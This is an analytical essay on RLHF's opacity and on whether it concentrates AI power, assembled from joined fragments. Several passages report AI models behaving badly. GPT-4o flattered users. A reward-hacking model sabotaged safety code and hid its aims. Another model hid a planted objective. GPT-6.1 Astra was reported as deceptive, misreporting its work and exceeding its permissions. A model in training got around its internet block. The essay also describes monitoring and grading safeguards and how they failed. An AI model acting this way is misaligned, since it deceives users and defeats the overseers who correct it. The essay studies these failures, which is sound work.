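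Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company relied on the evaluations and user tests and released the model, which it later said was the wrong decision.

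The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

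This is weaker evidence of opacity than it first appears, because researchers had already linked preference training to sycophancy by 2023. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect that training on user approval would make the model more sycophantic, but it had no test for this. The combined effect of the changes was harder to foresee. Ten changes can form 45 pairs and more than 1,000 combinations, far too many to train and test separately. The thumbs signal is a plausible but unproven cause, since OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes one change at a time.

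### Rewards with effects far from where they apply

A second OpenAI case is less serious but easier to trace. After the company launched GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins 175% more often, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The main source was "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. One of the reward signals used to train it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others.

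The habit then spread to models without that personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit elsewhere, especially when developers reuse the model's answers as examples or preference data. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The discovery came too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5, which mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 had.

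Rewards can also spread worse behaviour than a verbal habit. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pre-trained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program early so the testing software records a success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in its own training and knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

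At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its scores on unrelated tests of misbehaviour got worse. When researchers asked it to work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Nobody had trained it to do either. After ordinary RLHF, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

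Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated. The researchers think that the model otherwise learns to associate cheating with being a bad character in general, and that permission breaks the association.

This result supports the opacity criticism more strongly than the GPT-4o episode does. The rewards and tasks were the same with and without the permission, so a developer who examined only the rewards could not have predicted such different behaviour. But the researchers had chosen vulnerable tasks and taught the tricks first, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers also had reason to look for this behaviour. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas,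 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code began to say that AI should enslave humans. A developer who knows about these results can test for the same pattern, even without a theory that predicts when it will appear.

Developers don't always know what they have rewarded, either. OpenAI found that it had accidentally shown automated graders the written reasoning of some models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during reinforcement learning. Developers try to avoid this because a model penalised for admitting a trick in its reasoning may learn to keep using the trick without mentioning it. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise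 have caused. Better record-keeping could prevent this kind of surprise without any advance in understanding neural networks.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

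According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less inclined to become "lazy" when a task got difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. This improvement may help to explain the problem, since a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should ask for permission.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still described the model as held back. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company plans to keep the underlying model and train it with more reinforcement learning, though the outlet was summarising another newspaper's report.

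Unlike with GPT-4o, OpenAI's testing revealed the behaviour after training but before release. The company had evidently not predicted it before training, or it would hardly have planned an October launch. The case still supports the opacity criticism, but good tests make the lack of prediction much less dangerous. Published accounts don't give scores for the failed tests or identify the rewards responsible, so nobody outside the company can say whether human feedback contributed.

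These cases don't show how often training goes wrong, because a round that does what its developers expected attracts no attention. Good test results also have limits. Ulurmak and Kurban argue in their survey that rewards and safety scores can improve while the qualities they are supposed to measure remain uncertain.

Even without a theory that predicts what training will do, developers can try a smaller run first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied how models from smaller runs behaved. This only works for behaviour that appears at the smaller scale. Developers can use Khatri and colleagues' curves to forecast how many problems a model will learn to solve in a longer run, but not whether it will exceed its authority while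 solving them.

### Reading the preference data

A developer could also look for problems in the data before training on it, but 100,000 comparisons are too many to read, and each one records only which answer was preferred. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an early attempt to summarise such data, reverses Constitutional AI by deriving written principles from existing preferences. An AI judge then tests how well the principles explain those preferences.

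Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, go further and measure how strongly people favour each feature of an answer. Their method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each of the two answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to any pair.
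3. A language model looks at pairs with a high value for a feature and describes it in a few words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers discard descriptions that fail to match the feature on other pairs.
4. A regression estimates how each feature affects the chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The last step uses the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the difference between the answers on the feature, ℓ is the difference in their word counts, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A positive β means that people tend to prefer the answer with more of the feature.

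Movva and colleagues applied this to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Some of the largest effects were in Chatbot Arena votes.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 data) | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
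| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7% |

The first and third rows conflict, so a developer who mixes these datasets may be training a model on contradictory preferences about safety. The first row may also explain why training on a later set of Chatbot Arena votes made Ivison and colleagues' model much less safe. If those votes penalised refusals as heavily, a check like this would have shown the risk before training.

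The method also shows what a dataset can't teach. If both answers in every pair refuse a request, the votes contain no information about refusals. People received the same instructions for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, but the answers they compared differed in different ways. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and varied mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which was told to give four answers with diverse values, and they varied more in content. A developer can check how the answers vary before paying anyone to label the pairs.

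The researchers then used their findings to relabel harmful examples in the Chatbot Arena set, which raised a reward model's safety score on a standard test by 37% with no loss of overall performance. This is close to the kind of prediction that would refute the opacity criticism, since they identified a harmful preference in the data, corrected it and got the improvement they expected. But the test measured only the reward model, and training a policy against it could still have unexpected results.

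Their features also leave part of people's choices unexplained. The researchers used a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The named features scored 0.672 on average, and a reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766. They estimated that the features account for 67% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. A policy could still learn from the third that the features don't capture. The method also finds correlations, so a feature may predict people's choices without causing them. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a reward model can learn a correlation as easily as a cause.

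Annotators' written reasons for their choices provide a partial check on the features. In one dataset, 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one feature that was active for the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% that matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted people's choices and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful.

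### Reward models with named objectives

Developers can also build a reward model out of parts that people can understand. The model rates an answer separately for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and brevity, then combines the ratings in a weighted sum. A developer who sees an odd total can check which rating produced it, and can change a weight without collecting new comparisons. However, collecting ratings for each quality usually costs more than collecting simple choices between two answers. The labels can also be misleading, because a "helpfulness" rating may still depend mostly on the answer's length.

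Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model to choose the qualities rather than picking them by hand. The model lists reasons to prefer each of two options and groups those reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. Their software then finds the direction in an embedding model that corresponds to each dimension. When a person makes a choice, the system can show what it inferred, for example that the person likes emotional films, and let the person correct it.

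In two experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and the other on films, limiting the preference model to these dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and people's corrections improved them further. The method works less well on language models' answers, which matter most for RLHF. Fifteen named dimensions captured 6% of the variation between such answers, compared with 14% to 17% for the other topics tested. The best possible set of 15 dimensions, including ones nobody could name, would have captured about seven times as much of the variation between language models' answers. The researchers didn't test whether people could use the dimensions to correct a chatbot's reward model.

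In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used several reward signals, knew what each one measured, and could set their weights, but it still failed to foresee how the model would behave after training on the combination. Scoring named objectives separately makes the reward easier to inspect, but developers still have to find out what the policy learns from it.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can also examine the finished model. To test how well this works, they need a model with a known problem. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic created one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on invented documents which claimed that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that this second stage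 had left out. The model had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, whatever they rewarded. It also learned to hide this aim when asked about it.

Four teams then had three days to discover what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included searching the data, questioning the model in unusual ways, and using sparse autoencoders to look at its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

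This result is encouraging for developers, who have all of that access to their own models. But four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the one failure could reflect the team's skill as well as its lack of access. The exercise was also easier than a real audit. The teams knew there was something to find, while GPT-4o's testers had only a feeling that something was off. The training data also contained documents that explicitly described the biases. No document would have described the goblin habit, which came from a reward signal.

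### Ignorance and secrecy

The fourth team's failure points to two separate problems for outsiders. Sometimes nobody knows why a model behaves as it does, and sometimes the developer knows, or could find out, but outsiders can't see the evidence. Publishing the training data would solve only the second problem. OpenAI had all of GPT-4o's training data and still missed the flattery. But its public account omits the weights of the reward signals and all of the feedback, so outside researchers can't test its explanation. The company also admitted that its release notes had said too little about what had changed.

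The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) suggests that AI companies are becoming more secretive. It rates them out of 100 on how much they disclose about building and releasing their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed many of the questions and the group of companies between editions, so the fall doesn't precisely measure a change in behaviour. The index covers much more than human feedback, but training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

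Lambert writes in his textbook that no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This may be partly because some of the most open developers avoid buying such data, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3. Researchers can learn a great deal from public datasets of human preferences, such as the seven that Movva and colleagues studied, but they can't assume that the large laboratories' private data reflects the same preferences.

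Casper and colleagues proposed a list of disclosures in 2023 that would help outsiders to judge a model trained with RLHF. For the human feedback, developers would describe:

- how they selected and trained the people who gave it
- how they chose the examples for those people to judge
- what kind of feedback they collected
- how they checked its quality, including how often the judges agreed.

Developers would also explain how they fitted the reward model, how it handled disagreement between people, and how it and the policy performed in tests. The rest of the list covers audits, expected risks, and plans to watch for problems after release. Ouyang and colleagues had published much of this for InstructGPT in 2022, including how they screened their labellers and how many prompts they used, so little of the proposal is unprecedented.

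These disclosures would let outsiders look for known causes of trouble, such as a group of labellers that dislikes refusals, and check a company's account of a failure. They would not let anyone fully predict a model's behaviour. Preference data can contain private conversations, and it costs enough that a company may not want to give it to competitors. These reasons for withholding information apply much less to a description of who the labellers were or how often they agreed.

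### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have structured safety documentation for every frontier reinforcement learning run, which developers would have to write before continuing the run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI treats them as an aim rather than a standard it already meets, because each advance in AI brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

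Several of the proposed measures deal with the failures described above. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists them:

- Developers would check training data, using both people and AI agents, for tasks that reward cheating.
- Graders would penalise attempts to exploit a test, but would not see the model's written reasoning.
- Developers would measure how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which training has to stop.
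- Records of the model's actions would go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

Developers would also track every use of a model's outputs, such as writing training data or grading other models, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If a model turned out to be misaligned, they could then find what it had influenced. Such a record might have shown OpenAI where the goblins were spreading. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run would answer for safety in their performance reviews.

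The proposal relies less on prediction than the term "safety case" suggests. In its November update, OpenAI says the company relies more heavily on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain at that stage that a model is aligned. A developer can argue that a run is safe without knowing what the model will learn, if the model can't do much harm and somebody will notice any attempt to do harm.

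But those safeguards can also fail. On 20 September, a week before the proposal, a model in training at OpenAI (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got around the block on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The same report describes a new control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The September guidelines also recommend that a run pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

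OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring system added 20% to the cost of running the models it monitored. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process, and it says the new requirements slow its releases.

The proposal does much less about secrecy. The reviewers with a veto are the company's own managers, who are also under pressure to release models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees decisions. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not what happens once a model is in use. Outsiders would also need evidence they could check. OpenAI later published figures on how its models had improved at predicting text, as a possible basis for limits shared between companies. But the figures came from its internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that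 nobody else can verify them.

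## Who can afford to do RLHF well?

The argument that RLHF centralises AI has four steps:

1. To do RLHF well, a developer needs human judgements that it has to buy, a lot of computing, skilled staff, and a product whose users supply feedback.
2. Only a few companies have all of these.
3. The best models therefore come from those companies.
4. Those companies also decide what counts as a good answer for everybody who uses their models.

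Power over models' capabilities can be widely spread while power over their values is concentrated, or the reverse. Twenty developers could build equally good models but train them all on the preferences of similar people, while a single dominant company could offer models with very different outlooks.

### Who buys human data?

Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to grade and improve models' answers. The Information reported in July 2026, based on the company's financial documents, that Mercor had taken in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, accounted for $559 million of this (about 91%). Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and newer laboratories such as Reflection AI and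 Thinking Machines Lab.

These figures show who pays one vendor, but not why others pay so little. A small developer may be unable to afford Mercor, or may not need a hundred doctors. Some of the revenue also comes from outside RLHF, since Mercor sells tests of finished models as well as training data.

The pattern is older than Mercor. *Feeding the machine*, an article for The Verge (Dzieza and Field, 2025), describes Appen, an Australian vendor that earned 80% of its revenue from Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon. Its market value has fallen by 97% since August 2020. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, rival laboratories took their business elsewhere, and demand at Handshake, a competing vendor, tripled overnight. The vendors seem to depend on a few buyers more than the buyers depend on any one vendor.

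Many vendors supply human data, so a small developer can find one but may have to wait. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 suppliers of human data work between them. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that vendors favour customers with large budgets, a famous name or the potential to place large orders later. He compares getting access to the best vendors with getting Nvidia's newest chips, where it helps to know the right people.

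He also warns that the default terms of these contracts often forbid buyers to publish what they make with the data. This doesn't hurt a company that sells access to a private model, but a non-profit that wants others to build on its work loses much of the benefit of buying the data, and the next open project has to pay for its own. The largest recent public collections of human preferences, called HelpSteer, came from Nvidia, a wealthy company.

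Mercor forecasts that foundation-model developers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. It made this forecast while raising money from investors who worried about its dependence on a few customers, so it had a reason to be optimistic. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor completed the fundraising in November and now offers its services to ordinary businesses. But a business that pays Mercor, such as a bank that wants an AI agent tested, isn't necessarily training a model.

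### Do five companies really spend $10 billion?

Dzieza and Field put laboratories' spending on training data at over $10 billion for 2025, with "the vast majority coming from five or so companies". They say there are no good statistics and attribute the figure to rough estimates from investors and industry insiders. They don't name the companies or explain how anyone arrived at the total.

The vendors' revenues in the same article fall well short of that figure. Scale reportedly expected $2 billion for 2025, and Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. Mercor was earning at an annual rate of $500 million by September, Handshake at $150 million by November, and a smaller vendor, Micro1, at $100 million. These add up to about $3.75 billion. Annual rates overstate the yearly revenue of fast-growing companies. Mercor's documents imply that it took in only about $360 million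 in 2025. Growth at Surge, the remaining vendors and the laboratories' own labellers would have to account for more than $6 billion.

Anthropic's finances are another reason to doubt the $10 billion estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on computing, which left $2.9 billion for salaries, data and everything else. If five companies had split a $10 billion data bill equally, Anthropic would have spent $2 billion of that remainder on data. The $10 billion estimate can be right only if other companies bought much more data than Anthropic did, or if it covers more than human work. The claim that a handful of buyers dominate is better supported, because it fits Mercor's documents and Appen's history.

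The market has grown quickly since then. Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $2 billion by June 2026, and Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, put Handshake's at nearly $1 billion. So $10 billion may be more plausible for 2026 than for 2025.

Part of the growth comes from grading rubrics. People who write them told Dzieza and Field that one rubric often takes 10 hours or more, and vendors said that laboratories order tens or hundreds of thousands for one training run. At 10 hours each, 50,000 rubrics take half a million hours. Surge pays its workers around $30 an hour, so wages would come to $15 million before the vendor adds its margin, and a doctor or lawyer would probably charge more. Few developers can pay $15 million, which is 30 times the price of Lambert's small contract for comparisons.

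China has its own market for AI training data, with large buyers. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that a record of how someone used an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440), and a complete record of a work task for about 10,000 yuan. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost between $1.5 million and $4.4 million. Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly in talks to invest in UniPat, a data company less than a year old, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Mercor also wants Chinese model developers as customers and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. There are therefore more than five serious buyers worldwide, but the additional ones are also large.

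### What do the laboratories spend?

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai, which are Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, had to disclose their accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of the company's projections.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
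|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

At these rates, Anthropic spent about 23 times as much in a year as MiniMax and 16 times as much as Z.ai. The table doesn't list bought data separately. If it is included in other costs, MiniMax spent at most $86 million on it in nine months, and probably far less.

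The two Chinese budgets show that a company can build competitive models without spending billions of dollars a year, but can still lose a lot of money doing so. Z.ai spent more than $11 for every dollar it earned, and MiniMax nearly $6, so both needed investors willing to cover years of losses. Universities and charities rarely have such backers.

Staff costs are lower than the other numbers might suggest. MiniMax's wage bill comes to $64 million a year and Z.ai's to $144 million, for all their work and not only post-training. But richer companies can outbid them for the most experienced people. When Meta was recruiting top researchers, Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to them and offered them enormous pay packages, according to Epoch AI's newsletter essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

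### How much of the world's computing do they control?

The same essay estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world total. The author calls these estimates tentative. The Google and Meta laboratories' use is especially hard to measure because their parent companies also use the chips to recommend videos and choose advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies.

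The leaders' share of computing power may rise. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's had been growing about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and kept up that difference, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, since the two companies can't outgrow the supply of chips for long. Meanwhile, renting chips has become about 30% more expensive in 2026, including for small teams.

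These shares matter more for pre-training and for serving users than for RLHF. On 1.7 million H100s, all of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero would take under four minutes. A 30% rise in price would add $61,000 to the run's cost of about $202,000. Many universities could raise the money for one such run. Large laboratories have an advantage because they can afford dozens of failed attempts and far longer training on verifiable rewards. Ordinary preference training takes much less computing than R1-Zero did, so the premise about computing is the weakest part of the case that RLHF itself centralises AI.

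### Who sees what users prefer?

A developer with a popular product can collect feedback from its users at little extra cost, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. But the developer of an open-weight model does not see the conversations people have with it on their own machines.

Developers can use Chatbot Arena to get feedback from real people without needing a product or paying labellers. Visitors to the website enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that the feedback was very unevenly distributed.

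| Developers | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| Other developers of closed models | 21.8% |
| 83 open-weight models combined | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open models combined | 8.9% |

The website showed some companies' models much more often than other companies' models. On some days, OpenAI's or Google's models had up to 34% of the contests, about ten times the highest share for Ai2. Companies could also test unreleased versions in private, and Meta tried 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. Each private version collects votes as well as a score. The organisers release only a fraction of the data they collect, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), so outsiders can't get as much data as these companies from public files.

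LMArena disputed several of these points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused its critics of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. But Singh and colleagues' two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, which is nearly the same. Most of the disagreement is over whether to count only fully open models, whose data and methods are also public. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the main estimates but no longer names the companies.

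LMArena also says that any developer may test as many private versions as the site has room for. It had tested nine versions for Cohere, where most of the critics work, since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It says larger companies submit more models because they make more. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought LMArena's first public reply avoided the main problem, which is that a company could test dozens of versions and publish only the highest score. LMArena later calculated that this adds about 11 points to a rating after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in.

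LMArena says in its defence that it shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy the site more that way. This is a sensible policy for a website, but it gives the most feedback to developers who are already ahead, which supports the centralisation argument.

When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Even if it did, it would mostly show that a model can learn what visitors to one website like. Ivison and colleagues' poor results with later Arena votes and OpenAI's experience with the thumbs signal are reasons not to assume that more user feedback makes a better model.

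Developers without many users can also buy some of the user data they lack. 硅星人 describes the founder of a profitable application who asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice. The friend suggested giving up the product and selling its data instead. Developers with enough money may therefore be able to buy most of the advantage of having users, although nobody sells feedback from as many people as use ChatGPT.

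### Do open-weight models refute the claim?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba in China have released strong models that anyone can download, as has Mistral in France. If only a few American companies could do post-training well, the gap should be much wider.

This refutes the strongest version of the claim, but it doesn't show that developers with little money can compete. 硅星人 puts Moonshot's valuation at $50 billion. Alibaba is one of the largest companies in China, and Mistral announced in September 2025 that it had raised €1.7 billion. Perhaps one or two dozen companies can build a competitive model from scratch, rather than five, and nearly all of them have access to hundreds of millions of dollars.

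The four-month gap is also a poor measure of RLHF in particular. Comparisons of overall capability rely mostly on questions with right answers, where verifiable rewards help most, and barely measure how well a model handles a vague request or an upset user. Some followers may also be close behind because they train on the leaders' outputs, in which case the leaders have paid for part of the followers' progress.

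A fairer test of RLHF's own role is whether a small team can post-train somebody else's model well. Ai2 did this with Tülu 3 for an estimated $1 million or more, without buying human data. That is a lot for a university department but very little next to Z.ai's budget. On this evidence, pre-training and long runs of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks exclude small developers more than RLHF does.

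The leading AI companies earn far more than competitors whose models are only a few months behind. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports an analysis of 34 leading AI startups in which Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of the revenue. The two companies also burn through more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. Their customers and investors pay for data and experiments that competitors can't match, so the followers may find it harder to stay only four months behind. People who just want to use a good model are in a better position because an open-weight developer has already done the RLHF, but they depend on a fairly small group of companies continuing to give their models away.

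### Whose idea of a good answer?

The spread of open-weight models reveals little about whose preferences all these models reflect. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. People over 65 and widowed people were among those whose views the models reflected worst.

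Human feedback seems to have changed whose views the models' answers resembled. Answers from models with only pre-training were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while answers from models trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. One of OpenAI's feedback-trained models gave answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a rate no large group of Americans matches. This narrowing fits Casper and colleagues' warning about relying on a single reward score.

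Multiple-choice polls are an artificial way to find out what a model will tell people, though. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models gave substantially different answers when they could respond freely, and that small changes in wording altered the results. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) avoided the problem in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* by asking about 10,000 Americans to judge written answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The study measured perceived slant, which isn't the same as bias, and didn't isolate the effect of RLHF. But it shows that models from different companies can have a similar slant, so competition alone may not produce a range of views.

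The similarity may arise because rival laboratories hire labellers through the same vendors, and because a model that learns from another model's answers or verdicts can pick up its preferences. Labellers also have limited freedom, since they follow written instructions that the buyer has approved. OpenAI's staff, not its users, decided how much weight to give users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in GPT-4o. Much of the power over models' values therefore lies with the people who write the instructions, rubrics and constitutions, who are far fewer than the labellers.

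More developers in more countries would bring in other influences, but these might not come from the public. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered there to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese laboratory has to meet government requirements as well as its labellers' preferences.

Changing a model's outlook is much cheaper than building the model. When Westwood and colleagues instructed models to be neutral, readers found the models' answers closer to neutral. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it on different preferences. Most people never do either, and the hundreds of millions who use ChatGPT mostly get the defaults OpenAI chose.

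## Can feedback and training be spread more widely?

A group that wants a model with different defaults needs know-how, human judgements, computing power and a say in how the model weighs one person's preferences against another's. Most projects that try to spread RLHF beyond the large laboratories supply only one or two of these.

### Open recipes

Know-how has spread furthest. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the data, code, tests and intermediate models behind Ai2's post-training, along with notes on methods that hadn't worked. This was unusual, as none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data as of November 2024. The recipe starts from Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.1 models and applies supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

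The 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 on 12 tests, compared with 74.1 for Meta's own post-trained version of the same model and 75.3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The whole lead over Meta's version comes from two tests, one of safety and the other AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges chat answers. Meta's version scored an average of 0.3 points higher on the other ten. At the smallest size, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 beat Tülu 3 by 66.5 to 65.1.

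For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, DPO raised the average score on ten tests from 77.5 to 79.6. About nine-tenths of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, the test that depends most on style, where the score rose from 30.4 to 49.8. DPO also lowered the maths score from 63.4 to 59.9, but training with verifiable rewards then raised it to 67.3. A team with an open recipe can therefore match a large company's post-training on most tests.

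Tülu 3 also depended on richer companies. Meta had paid for the pre-training, and OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o judged the preference pairs. Ai2's later Olmo 3 project removed the dependence on Meta by publishing its own pre-training as well. According to *Olmo 3*, the main reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took nine of those days and would account for about $440,000 of the total.

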